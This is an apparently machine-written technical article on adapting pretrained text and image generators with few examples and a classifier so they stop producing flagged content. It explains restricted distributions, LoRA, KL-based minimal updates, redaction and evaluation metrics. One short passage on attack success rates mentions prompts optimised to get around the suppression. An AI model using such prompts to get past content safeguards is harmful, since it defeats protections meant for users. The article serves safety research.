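# Fine-tuning pretrained generative models on few examples to suppress flagged content

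## How a pretrained generator is adapted to stop producing flagged content

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training examples. Most of the training happens once, at great expense, on data from across the internet, and the finished model reproduces both the good and the bad content in that data. A chatbot can write insults, and an image generator may return a nude figure when the user asked for a beach. One remedy is to train the model a little further, on a small set of examples, until it stops producing the unwanted content. A separate model, called a classifier, flags the unwanted outputs, and its labels guide the extra training.

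A generative model is a neural network made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. Each connection between units has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose model into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months to produce a base model, which they then refine in post-training with far less computation. A pretrained generator is any generative model that has been through pre-training. Adaptation, the further training that suppresses unwanted content, is a small part of post-training, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A flag is the classifier's mark on an item, and flagged content is whatever kind of content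 the developer has decided in advance to suppress.

### Three kinds of generator

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt $c$ and the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one, either by a random draw or by taking the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole reply $x$ is therefore a product over its positions:

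$$P(x \mid c) = \prod_t P(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it.

In *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024) used a public collection of comment threads to train a model that replies to online comments and sometimes insults the commenter. They removed many of the clean threads, which raised the share of training replies containing a word from a list of obscenities from one in fifty to about one in ten. Suppose such a model has written "Only an" and gives "expert" a probability of 0.10 and "idiot" a probability of 0.04 as the next word. Both probabilities can be read from the model, and training can directly lower the second.

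A generative adversarial network, or GAN, offers no such list. Its generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and turns it into a complete image $G(z)$ in one pass. During training a second network, the discriminator $D$, scores each image between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real training image and not one of the generator's. The two networks pull against each other on a single objective:

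$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Updates to the discriminator $D$ make it better at separating real from generated images, and updates to the generator $G$ raise the scores $D$ gives to generated ones. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) repeats the inventors' comparison of the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, $G$ generates images without $D$. A GAN gives no explicit probability for a particular image, so a method cannot directly lower the probability of a flagged one. Methods for GANs usually bring $D$ back and pass the suppression signal through it.

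Diffusion models start from pure noise and remove it in steps. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes this recipe as the basis of state-of-the-art generators of images, audio and video. For training, the developer takes a real image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

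The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. The network is trained to predict $\varepsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$, with the squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the software starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, subtracts part of that prediction, usually adds a little new noise, and repeats. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that each of these steps is easier than producing a whole image at once. The early models needed a thousand steps or more per image, and later sampling methods skip most of them. In a text-to-image system, the network also receives an encoding of the prompt at each step. An unwanted figure takes shape over many steps, so a flag on the finished picture does not identify any one step as the source.

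### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing to train from the existing weights instead of from random ones. If the pretrained weights are $\Phi_0$, fine-tuning ends at $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$. It gets there through many small steps, each of which moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a number measuring how far the model's behaviour is from the target. For a language model the ordinary version uses pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and maximises the log-probability of each answer token:

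$$\max_\Phi \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_t \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This objective raises the probability of good examples but has no term for bad ones. Much of the work on suppression involves finding a loss that includes such a term.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which is awkward with large models, because each adapted copy is as big as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so that the layer computes

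$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

and only $A$ and $B$ receive updates. The rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 8$, the full matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones together have 65,536, or 0.4 percent of that. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from an exact copy of the original model's behaviour. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one adaptation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Afterwards the developer can add $BA$ into $W_0$ once and for all, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as the original.

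*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Matching full fine-tuning also required adding matrices to all the layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention layers, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. Datasets for suppressing content are mostly small, so they are unlikely to exceed the matrices' capacity.

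Training only a few weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Zhang and colleagues note that changing few weights can alter a model's outputs greatly, and that changing all of them can leave the outputs the same. LoRA saves memory and storage, but preserving the rest of the model's behaviour depends on the loss.

### What counts as a few examples

In this literature, "few" means anywhere from about ten to about a thousand labelled items. The smallest sets come from settings where people do the labelling. In *Adapt then Unlearn*, Tiwary, Guha and colleagues (2023) show a user a batch of images from a GAN and ask them to mark the undesirable ones. They expect the marked set to be "of the order of tens or a few hundred". *Feature Unlearning for Pre-trained GANs and VAEs* (2023) describes a prototype interface in which users select the images that show the feature to remove.

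Such sets are limited by the labelers' patience and by how rarely the model produces flagged content. If the comment-reply model insults someone in 8 replies out of 100, collecting 100 insults takes about 1,250 replies. If it does so once in 1,000, collecting them takes about 100,000 replies, more than anyone will read. A classifier can label that many, which is much of its appeal. A method that uses one can therefore need a great deal of data and still share every other feature of the few-example setting. Zhang and colleagues had their classifier label one reply for each of about 176,000 training comments, far more than "few" usually means.

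The reported number of examples can also be misleading. It may include only the flagged items or both flagged and clean ones, and it may exclude other data the method needs. Tiwary and colleagues assume that the GAN's original training images are unavailable, as they usually are to anyone who downloads a model. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, instead keep the original training set available throughout. In one set of runs, they also generated and checked 400 to 2,000 new images per round and put the flagged ones into a separate collection used as fakes in training.

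Fine-tuning on a small, narrow set of examples can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses unrelated abilities. Tiwary and colleagues warn of this risk when a GAN is tuned directly on only a few images. Similarly, a comment-reply model tuned only on forty insults might stop insulting people but also lose its ability to write sentences.

### Sampling, flagging, updating and measuring

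The methods differ a good deal in their losses, but most of them follow a common procedure of four steps.

The developer first samples outputs from the model. For the comment-reply model, this means feeding in, say, 1,000 comments and storing the replies. Some methods start from outside examples instead, which here could be insults collected from the web. But the model's own samples show what it tends to produce, so training concentrates on outputs that would otherwise appear often. They also expose faults that the training data never contained. Kong and Chaudhuri give the example of blurred images, which an image model can produce without having seen any.

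Next, the classifier checks each reply. It may return a yes or no, or a score that the developer compares with a threshold, and for text it can also mark the offending words. If it flags 80 of the 1,000 replies, the flagged rate is 8 percent. Some of the 80 will be harmless, and the classifier will have missed some insults among the other 920. The training process cannot distinguish these errors from correct results.

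The loss used for the update usually has one part that makes flagged outputs less likely and another that holds everything else near where it was, which is why the 920 unflagged replies are worth keeping. If "idiot" is flagged in the reply "Only an idiot would read it that way", Zhang and colleagues' training lowers the probability of "idiot" after "Only an". At the other positions, it compares the new model's probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the original and penalises any difference. In a GAN, the flagged images can be given to the discriminator as further examples of fakes, so that the generator's updates lead away from them. Too much weight on the flagged outputs may make the model produce broken text, while too little lets the insults continue. Lowering the probability of "idiot" also raises the probability of some other word, and the restricted distribution gives an exact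 target for where that probability should go.

Finally the developer samples again, from the updated model and on comments that the update did not use, and measures two things.

One is the new flagged rate, which can take many samples to measure. With 80 flags in 1,000 replies, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 6 and 10 percent. That is precise enough for a starting figure. But if the adaptation brings the true rate down to one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 replies will contain no insults more than a third of the time, and the developer could easily report that the model no longer produces any. Kong and Chaudhuri, who call the flagged rate "invalidity", generate 50,000 images to measure it.

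The other is collateral change, meaning any change the adaptation caused in unflagged outputs. The flagged rate means little alone, because a model that answers every comment with a blank line has a flagged rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues give the old and new models the same comments and measure how much the wording of the replies overlaps and what share of them are identical. Both models always take the most probable token, so random sampling can't cause differences. They also count breakdowns such as endlessly repeated words. But the similarity scores cover all the replies, including those that ought to change, so a perfect score would mean that the adaptation had done nothing. For images, a common measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which scores how closely a set of generated images matches a set of real ones (lower is better). Kong and Chaudhuri compute it against only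 the real images that are not of the unwanted kind.

If the flagged rate is still too high, the developer can repeat the process with samples from the updated model. One of Kong and Chaudhuri's algorithms does this by drawing a new batch after each round, adding the newly flagged images to the collection and continuing training. They hypothesize that some unwanted images are harder to remove than others, and that later batches will contain more of these. A developer working in rounds should compare each updated model with the original rather than with the previous round's, because small changes add up.

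### Why not filter the outputs?

A developer could instead leave the generator unchanged and use the same classifier to block whatever it flags. Every unflagged output would then stay exactly as it was, which no adaptation can guarantee. But a filter takes extra memory and time on every request, while adaptation is done once. Related methods that steer a language model's choice of words during generation also add work to every request, and Zhang and colleagues note that this overhead grows with the list of things to avoid. Because a filter is separate software, anyone who has the weights can also run the model without it. UC San Diego's *Fighting AI Fire with ML Firepower*, an account of later work by Kong and Chaudhuri on image and speech generators, makes this point about third parties who obtain the source code. An adaptation is part of the weights, provided that the developer has merged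 any LoRA matrices into them, since a separate LoRA file is as easy to leave out as a filter. Even then, someone with the weights may be able to bring the unwanted content back by fine-tuning them again, but that takes data and some skill, whereas removing a filter can be as easy as deleting one line of code.

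## What the adapted model should produce instead

Suppose that when a classifier flags a reply, the filter makes the model generate new ones until one passes, rather than returning an error. Users never see a flagged reply, and the unflagged replies keep the same relative frequencies as before. Ideally, an adapted model would produce this distribution of replies without a filter. Because the distribution is exactly defined, it can serve as both a training target and a standard for judging the result.

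### The restricted distribution

Let $p_o(x \mid c)$ be the probability that the original model gives to output $x$ for prompt $c$, and let $m$ be the total probability of all flagged outputs. The restricted distribution is

$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p_o(x \mid c)}{1 - m} & \text{if } x \text{ is unflagged} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is flagged} \end{cases}$$

Dividing by $1-m$ makes the probabilities sum to one again. If flagged replies hold 8 percent of the probability, every unflagged reply becomes $1/0.92$, or about 1.087, times as likely. The ratio between the probabilities of any two unflagged replies stays the same. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is 100 times more likely to produce "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" than the same sentence with "Africa". If both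 sentences are unflagged, the ratio is still 100 in the restricted distribution, so removing the flagged outputs does not distort what the model has learned about where potatoes were first cultivated.

The adapted model should sample from the original distribution conditioned on the output being unflagged. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), conditioning is the only method that preserves the relative probabilities of everything allowed. Rejection sampling, which redraws until a reply is unflagged, achieves this exactly but needs $1/(1-m)$ draws per reply on average, where $m$ is the fraction of replies flagged. That is 1.09 draws when 8 percent of replies are flagged and 100 draws when 99 percent are.

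The definition relies on the classifier's flags, even when they are wrong. If the classifier misses an insult, that insult becomes 1.087 times as likely, like other unflagged content. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could make unflagged bad words more common in this way.

The definition also fails when every possible output for a prompt is flagged, because $1-m$ is then zero. A text-to-image model comes close to this when the user explicitly asks for the unwanted content. *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models* (Kong and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses a different target for such prompts. It pairs each unwanted prompt $c$ with a harmless reference prompt $\hat{c}$ and trains the model to respond to $c$ as it used to respond to $\hat{c}$, while keeping its responses to all other prompts the same. In one test, the unwanted phrase was "white belly" in descriptions of birds, and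 the reference prompt replaced it with other words. However, a harmless prompt such as "a day in the park" may occasionally produce a violent image, and this target leaves the model's responses to that prompt unchanged.

### Why this is the smallest possible change

Many other distributions also give flagged outputs zero probability, including that of a model that answers everything with a blank line. Zhang and colleagues choose among them by distance from the original, and they call the closest one a minimal targeted update. Their measure of distance is the KL divergence. For a candidate distribution $q$ it is

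$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_o) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p_o(x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

A short derivation shows that the restricted distribution is the closest. Take any $q$ that never produces a flagged output. For all the outputs it does produce, $p_o(x) = (1-m)\,p_{\text{new}}(x)$. Substituting this into the formula gives

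$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_o) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}) - \log(1-m)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate. The other term is zero only when $q$ equals $p_{\text{new}}$, so $p_{\text{new}}$ minimizes the sum, and the update must change the model by at least $-\log(1-m)$, or about 0.083 nats for $m = 0.08$. Kim and colleagues derive the same identity.

The identity also separates the necessary change from the collateral change. Suppose the original model gives a blank reply once in 10,000 replies. A model that always gives a blank reply is then $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2 nats, from the original. Removing the insults accounts for only 0.083 of those nats, and the rest is collateral change.

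Zhang and colleagues use the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the new distribution. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p_o \,\|\, q)$, averages over the old one and is infinite if $q$ rules out anything the original could produce. Every successful candidate would have the same infinite distance, so the forward version could not be used to choose the best one.

For small $m$, the KL divergence from the pretrained model is close to $m$, but it rises faster as flagged outputs become more common. It is 0.24 nats when 21 percent of outputs are flagged, 0.69 at 50 percent and 4.6 at 99 percent. The 21 percent figure is how often another of Zhang and colleagues' models adds unsupported names or other details when summarising news articles. They measured that rate on the most probable summary of each article, so it is only a rough estimate of $m$.

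The adapted model's average KL divergence from the pretrained model also depends on how the flagged outputs are spread over the prompts. If every comment has an 8 percent chance of drawing an insult, the average divergence is 0.083 nats. If one comment in ten has an 80 percent chance and the others have none, the overall rate is still 8 percent, but the average divergence is 0.16 nats.

### Why a trained model only comes close

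Fine-tuning cannot reach the restricted distribution exactly. A language model computes its token probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. As Kim and colleagues point out, every reply possible before fine-tuning therefore remains possible afterwards, though perhaps very unlikely.

Software could instead set the probability of a banned word to zero at each step and rescale the rest. That guarantees that the word never appears, but it produces a different distribution from discarding every reply that contains the word. Suppose half of the model's replies begin with "Only", 16 percent of those go on to an insult, and none of the other replies do. Discarding the insulting replies leaves "Only" at the start of about 46 percent of the rest. Blocking the insult as it is about to appear leaves "Only" at the start of 50 percent, because the block has no effect on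 earlier words. Kim and colleagues make the same point with a sentence about mosquitoes that leads naturally to the word "malaria". Zhang and colleagues set their training target token by token, so it too only approximates the restricted distribution over whole replies.

Kim and colleagues also prove a general limit, assuming the widely believed conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find (P ≠ NP). A model might write a hard puzzle followed by a guess at the answer, with a classifier that flags wrong answers. A model with exactly the restricted distribution would write only solvable puzzles, so we could quickly tell from its probabilities which puzzles have solutions, which is impossible if the conjecture is true. Insults are not like these puzzles, and in practice limited training data and the softmax are probably more important obstacles.

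A model that can only come close may err in either of two directions. It may still produce some flagged outputs, or it may stop producing some harmless ones. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, studied this choice with a model that writes mathematical proofs, where a proof checker flagged the wrong ones. They trained towards the restricted distribution with a family of divergences that runs from forward to reverse KL. Near the reverse end, a single attempt was more often correct, but the proofs were less varied. Near the forward end, the model kept more of its variety and solved more theorems when it had many attempts, at the price of more wrong proofs. (Rewarding unflagged outputs while penalising distance from the original leads to a softened version of the same target.)

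The restricted distribution itself involves no such compromise, since it has no flagged outputs and leaves the odds between all the others untouched. The conflict arises because a model can't take on just any shape. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, work out an extreme case in which the model is a bell curve of fixed width that can only slide left or right. Let $p_1$ be the unwanted distribution and $p_2$ the wanted one, both bell curves of that width. If the model must lie at least $\alpha$ nats from $p_1$, where $\alpha$ is at least $\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)$, then its smallest possible distance from $p_2$ is

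$$\varepsilon = \left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_2)}\right)^2$$

When both distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 2 apart, a model that matches $p_2$ perfectly is 2 nats from $p_1$. Pushing it to 4.5 nats from $p_1$ moves it 0.5 nats away from $p_2$. Neural networks are far more flexible than this model, but their outputs share weights, so lowering the probability of one output tends to change the probabilities of others.

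### Data redaction and data deletion

In their earlier paper on GANs, Kong and Chaudhuri define a slightly different goal, which they call data redaction. The adapted model should learn the distribution of the training data, $p_{\text{data}}$, restricted to everything outside the set of unwanted outputs, $\Omega$. Zhang and colleagues instead restrict the distribution of the original model's outputs.

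A minimal targeted update and data redaction would have the same target if the model had learned its data perfectly. Suppose, however, that 10 percent of the training photos show cats but the model draws cats only 5 percent of the time. A minimal targeted update that removes nudity should leave cats underrepresented, while data redaction should also correct their frequency. Redaction therefore needs access to the training data, and some changes that are repairs under redaction would be collateral damage under a minimal targeted update.

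Data deletion differs from both goals because it aims for the model that would have resulted from training without certain items. Privacy laws that let people demand the removal of their data prompted much of the work on deletion. Kong and Chaudhuri give a simple example of a model that is trained without unwanted items but still produces them.

In one example, the data follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Values below -1.5 or above 1.5 are unwanted, and they make up 13.4 percent of the distribution. The model is also a bell curve, and training fits its mean and standard deviation to the data. If all the unwanted values are deleted and the model is fitted again with plenty of data, the new standard deviation is about 0.74, and the refitted curve still extends past the limits.

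| Distribution | Beyond ±1.5 (unwanted) | Within ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.4% | 38% |
| Refitted after deletion | 4.3% | 50% |
| Restricted | 0% | 44% |

Deletion removes only about two thirds of the unwanted output. It also causes collateral change by crowding too many values into the middle. Both faults arise because a bell curve has no sharp edges, and the fitting procedure fills in the gap the deletion left.

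A neural network can draw much sharper boundaries, so the example proves that the problem can occur but doesn't show how large it is in practice. Kong and Chaudhuri tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. About 13 percent of their original GAN's images were airplanes. They removed airplanes and similar pictures from the training data and trained a new GAN for 200 passes through the rest, but the classifier still flagged 6.2 percent of its images as airplanes. Redaction brought the original GAN down to 1.2 percent in 30 passes. The comparison somewhat favours redaction, because the same classifier guided its training and measured the result. Some of the 6.2 percent may also be birds or ships that the classifier mistook for airplanes.

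Deletion is also limited because the unwanted output may have no counterpart in the training data. GANs sometimes produce smooth, convincing images that could be two different objects at once. Kong and Chaudhuri flagged such images by how uncertain a classifier was about their class. On CIFAR-10, no training images were flagged, so there was nothing to delete. At one threshold, redaction lowered the flagged rate only from 2.3 to 1.7 percent but improved the FID from 36.2 to 26.6. So few images were flagged that most of the FID improvement must have come from changes to unflagged ones.

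Large models can also produce unwanted content by combining harmless training data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set has no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the prompt "Mickey Mouse" produces a recognisable likeness because the set includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Bogen and colleagues also stress that a model that no longer outputs something may still hold the information in its weights. Suppression would therefore probably not satisfy a law that required removing a person's data from training.

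### Measuring the flagged rate

The flagged rate estimates $m$ for the adapted model, averaged over the prompts the developer tests. For text, many researchers use Perspective, an online service that gives each passage a toxicity score between 0 and 1. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) use the usual threshold of 0.5 and cite earlier work in which labels at this threshold matched human raters' 88 percent of the time. Because Perspective changes over time, they rescored every competing method instead of copying published figures.

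They sample three continuations of each prompt and report both the highest score and the mean. The highest score reflects the risk of an occasional bad reply, but it depends on the number of samples. If each reply independently has an 8 percent chance of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag is 22 percent in three replies and 88 percent in 25. Maximum scores are therefore not comparable between papers that drew different numbers of samples.

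A GAN without prompts has a single flagged rate, but a text-to-image model's rate depends heavily on what people ask for. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) defines as how often prompts make the model generate the unwanted concept. For nudity, the prompts come from existing collections that tend to elicit inappropriate images. Stricter tests use prompts that a program has optimised to get around the suppression. A model with an attack success rate of 20 percent may still produce almost no flagged images in everyday use, so producing none on everyday prompts is poor evidence that a model will resist users who are trying to get them.

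### Measuring collateral change

Zhang and colleagues score the similarity of old and new replies in three ways. BLEU counts how many short word sequences the two have in common, ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, and sequence accuracy is the share of identical replies. When both models always choose the most probable token, a perfect token-by-token update changes only the replies that contained a flagged token, because rescaling the probabilities of the other tokens does not change their ranking. The comment-reply model had a flagged rate of 8.2 percent, so its ideal sequence accuracy is about 92 percent.

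Perplexity needs no pairs of replies. It measures how poorly a model predicts a given text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles to estimate how far the adapted model has moved from the original. Perplexity takes little compute and is easy to compare, but an update could make replies to online comments much blander without changing how well the model predicts encyclopedia text.

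The KL divergence between the old and new models is closer to the theory, and some evidence suggests it tracks the loss of other abilities. In *RL's Razor* (2025), researchers trained a small network on two image tasks and then fine-tuned it on one of them. The KL divergence on the fine-tuned task predicted how much the network forgot of the other, whichever training method they used. The link was weaker in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. A low KL divergence on the prompts used for adaptation is encouraging but can't replace tests on other prompts.

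For images, the FID passes two sets of pictures through an image-recognition network and compares the features it computes. If the features have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

An adapted model's score depends on which images its outputs are compared with. Kong and Chaudhuri use real images, which suits their goal of matching the data, and their score can improve during adaptation. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses images from the unedited model, so the unedited model scores zero and any change worsens the edited model's score. This second comparison better fits the idea of a minimal targeted update.

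Wu and colleagues also report the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. When they removed 100 celebrities from the image generator Stable Diffusion by editing its weights directly, the CLIP score on unrelated captions fell only from 26.5 to 26.2. The FID between the new images and the original model's images was 46. The new images still matched their captions but differed noticeably from the old ones, a change that can't be seen from the CLIP score alone.

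Averages over unrelated prompts can also miss damage to concepts close to the erased one. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) therefore adds a separate measure for concepts that resemble the erased one or are related to it in meaning, such as "camera" when the erased concept is "gun".

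## How a separate classifier produces the flags

The restricted distribution removes whatever the classifier flags, so the classifier has to match the content the developer wants to suppress. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a classifier for chatbot replies that counts a reply as unsafe only if it gives real help with something harmful, so rude replies pass. It would work well for training a model to stop explaining how to make weapons, but it wouldn't help train one to stop insulting commenters.

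### Forms of flag

The simplest flag is a yes or no for a whole output. This is enough to fine-tune on the unflagged outputs or to give the flagged ones to a GAN's discriminator as fakes. It doesn't show which part of an output caused the flag or how close the decision was.

Most classifiers compute a score before they give a yes or no. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, present a language model that reads a question, such as whether a text promotes violence, and then the text or image itself. The model's raw values for "yes" and "no" as the next token, $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$, give the score

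$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

and the software flags the item if $s$ exceeds 0.5. A developer who keeps the score can train hardest on the confident cases, leave out the doubtful ones, or move the threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses.

Researchers use different thresholds for flagging images. For NudeNet, a common detector of exposed body parts, *SafeVision* (2025) uses 0.5, while *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses 0.6. *SHIFT* (2026) also uses 0.6, but counts an image as inappropriate if NudeNet finds any of nine exposed body parts, including feet, armpits and bellies. This rule would flag most beach photographs. Two papers can therefore report different flagged rates for the same images.

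It is hard to mark single tokens or spans of text, as Zhang and colleagues do for toxic replies. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, first asked a strong language model to pick out the harmful words, and separately looked for words that were much more likely under an uncensored model than under a safety-trained one, but neither method gave sensible marks. They settled on having a language model judge whether each sentence is harmful, then marking every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences. This rougher method marks about a third of the words in harmful responses, many of them harmless on their own. Lenin and colleagues instead look for the onset, the point where a response turns harmful, and mark every token from there on. The onset seems more useful for adaptation because it is the last place where the model could have continued harmlessly.

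Li and colleagues turn token scores into a verdict on the whole response by flagging it once $k$ of its tokens exceed the threshold. As they raised $k$ from 1 to 10, the share of flags that were correct rose from about 84 to 98 percent, while the share of harmful responses caught fell from about 99 to 91 percent. They also used the token scores in training, to set how strongly to lower the probability of each token in a rejected reply. GPT-4.1 rated the resulting model less harmful than one trained on whole replies, but slightly less helpful (5.42 against 5.61 out of 10).

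The last form is a score with a usable gradient. An image classifier is a smooth function of the pixels, so its gradient shows how a small change to each pixel would change the score. If the generator is also smooth, the gradient can extend back to its weights, and training can lower the score directly, without sorting images into flagged and unflagged groups. This is harder for text because choosing a token is an abrupt step. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves the chosen token the same, so no useful gradient reaches the weights.

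### A classifier from a few minutes of labelling

The gradient can also steer the generator without changing it. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, trained a small classifier $r$ to estimate the probability that an image is acceptable. At each denoising step, the software works out what finished image $\hat{x}_0$ the diffusion model is heading for, and then shifts the predicted noise:

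$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) - \omega \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\; \nabla_{x_t} \log r(\hat{x}_0)$$

The gradient points towards images that the classifier scores as more acceptable, and $\omega$ sets how strongly the gradient affects sampling. The aim is to sample each image with probability proportional to its original probability times $r$. If $r$ were always 0 or 1, this would produce the restricted distribution.

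The classifier needed very few labels:

| Unwanted feature | Bad images labelled | Labelling time | Bad images before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7s with a crossbar | 10 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on pictures of churches | 30 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
| Human faces in pictures of a fish | 30 | at most 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Stray lettering in "A photo of a human" | 100 | at most 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |
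| Visibly broken bedrooms | 100 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |

Three techniques made this possible. For all but the simplest of the tasks where bad images were rare, Yoon and colleagues started from a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, so the labels only had to teach it the new distinction. For all of these tasks, they trained five classifiers, each on all the bad images and an equally large random sample of good ones. They multiplied the five scores, so one low score was enough to steer an image away. Where bad images were common, as with the fish, they worked in rounds and labelled new images from the already steered model. Three rounds of ten bad and ten good images worked better than thirty of each labelled at once.

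Steering also worked better than filtering with the same classifier. After the first round of labels for the fish, discarding every image that scored below 0.5 left faces in 32 percent of the remaining images, compared with 17.8 percent with steering. Steering probably pushes images well past the classifier's boundary, whereas a filter accepts anything just inside it. But strong steering can also make the images more alike, and Yoon and colleagues judged variety only by eye. Like a filter, steering adds computation to every image and is easy to remove.

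A later method, *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026), also steers an image generator with a classifier, but uses the existing detector NudeNet instead of collecting labels. Small label sets remain useful where no ready-made detector exists. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nude images on the forum 4chan, fine-tuned an image-recognition network on 164 pictures to detect AI undressing. The network made no mistakes on 42 test images, though a detector with a 7 percent error rate would do the same about one time in twenty.

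Sometimes no labels are necessary, because general-purpose models can follow a written policy. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, had such models apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts that the researchers had labelled themselves. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.5, did as well with the written rules as with ten example posts for each kind of violation. Specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags compared with bare category names, and brought the flags closer to human judgement. A developer could use a model like this to flag a few thousand samples, then use those flags to adapt a generator.

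### Current classifiers and their accuracy

The makers of the toxicity-scoring service Perspective have deprecated it, and according to Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, platforms are turning to language models instead. Two measures describe how well these work. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of truly bad items that the classifier flags. The F1 score combines them:

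$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Lenin and colleagues collected F1 scores (in percent) on six public test sets of chatbot responses:

| Classifier | Maker | Weights | Average F1 | Worst and best test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Astroware AI | 0.8 billion | 83.6 | 71.9 to 96.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Alibaba | 4 billion | 83.6 | 69.8 to 92.7 |
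| Shieldstral | Mistral AI | 3 billion | 82.5 | 62.0 to 93.5 |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | 81.4 | 64.2 to 94.7 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | OpenAI | 20 billion | 80.9 | 63.8 to 93.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | 68.9 | 42.5 to 88.9 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 27 billion | 65.6 | 52.4 to 83.0 |

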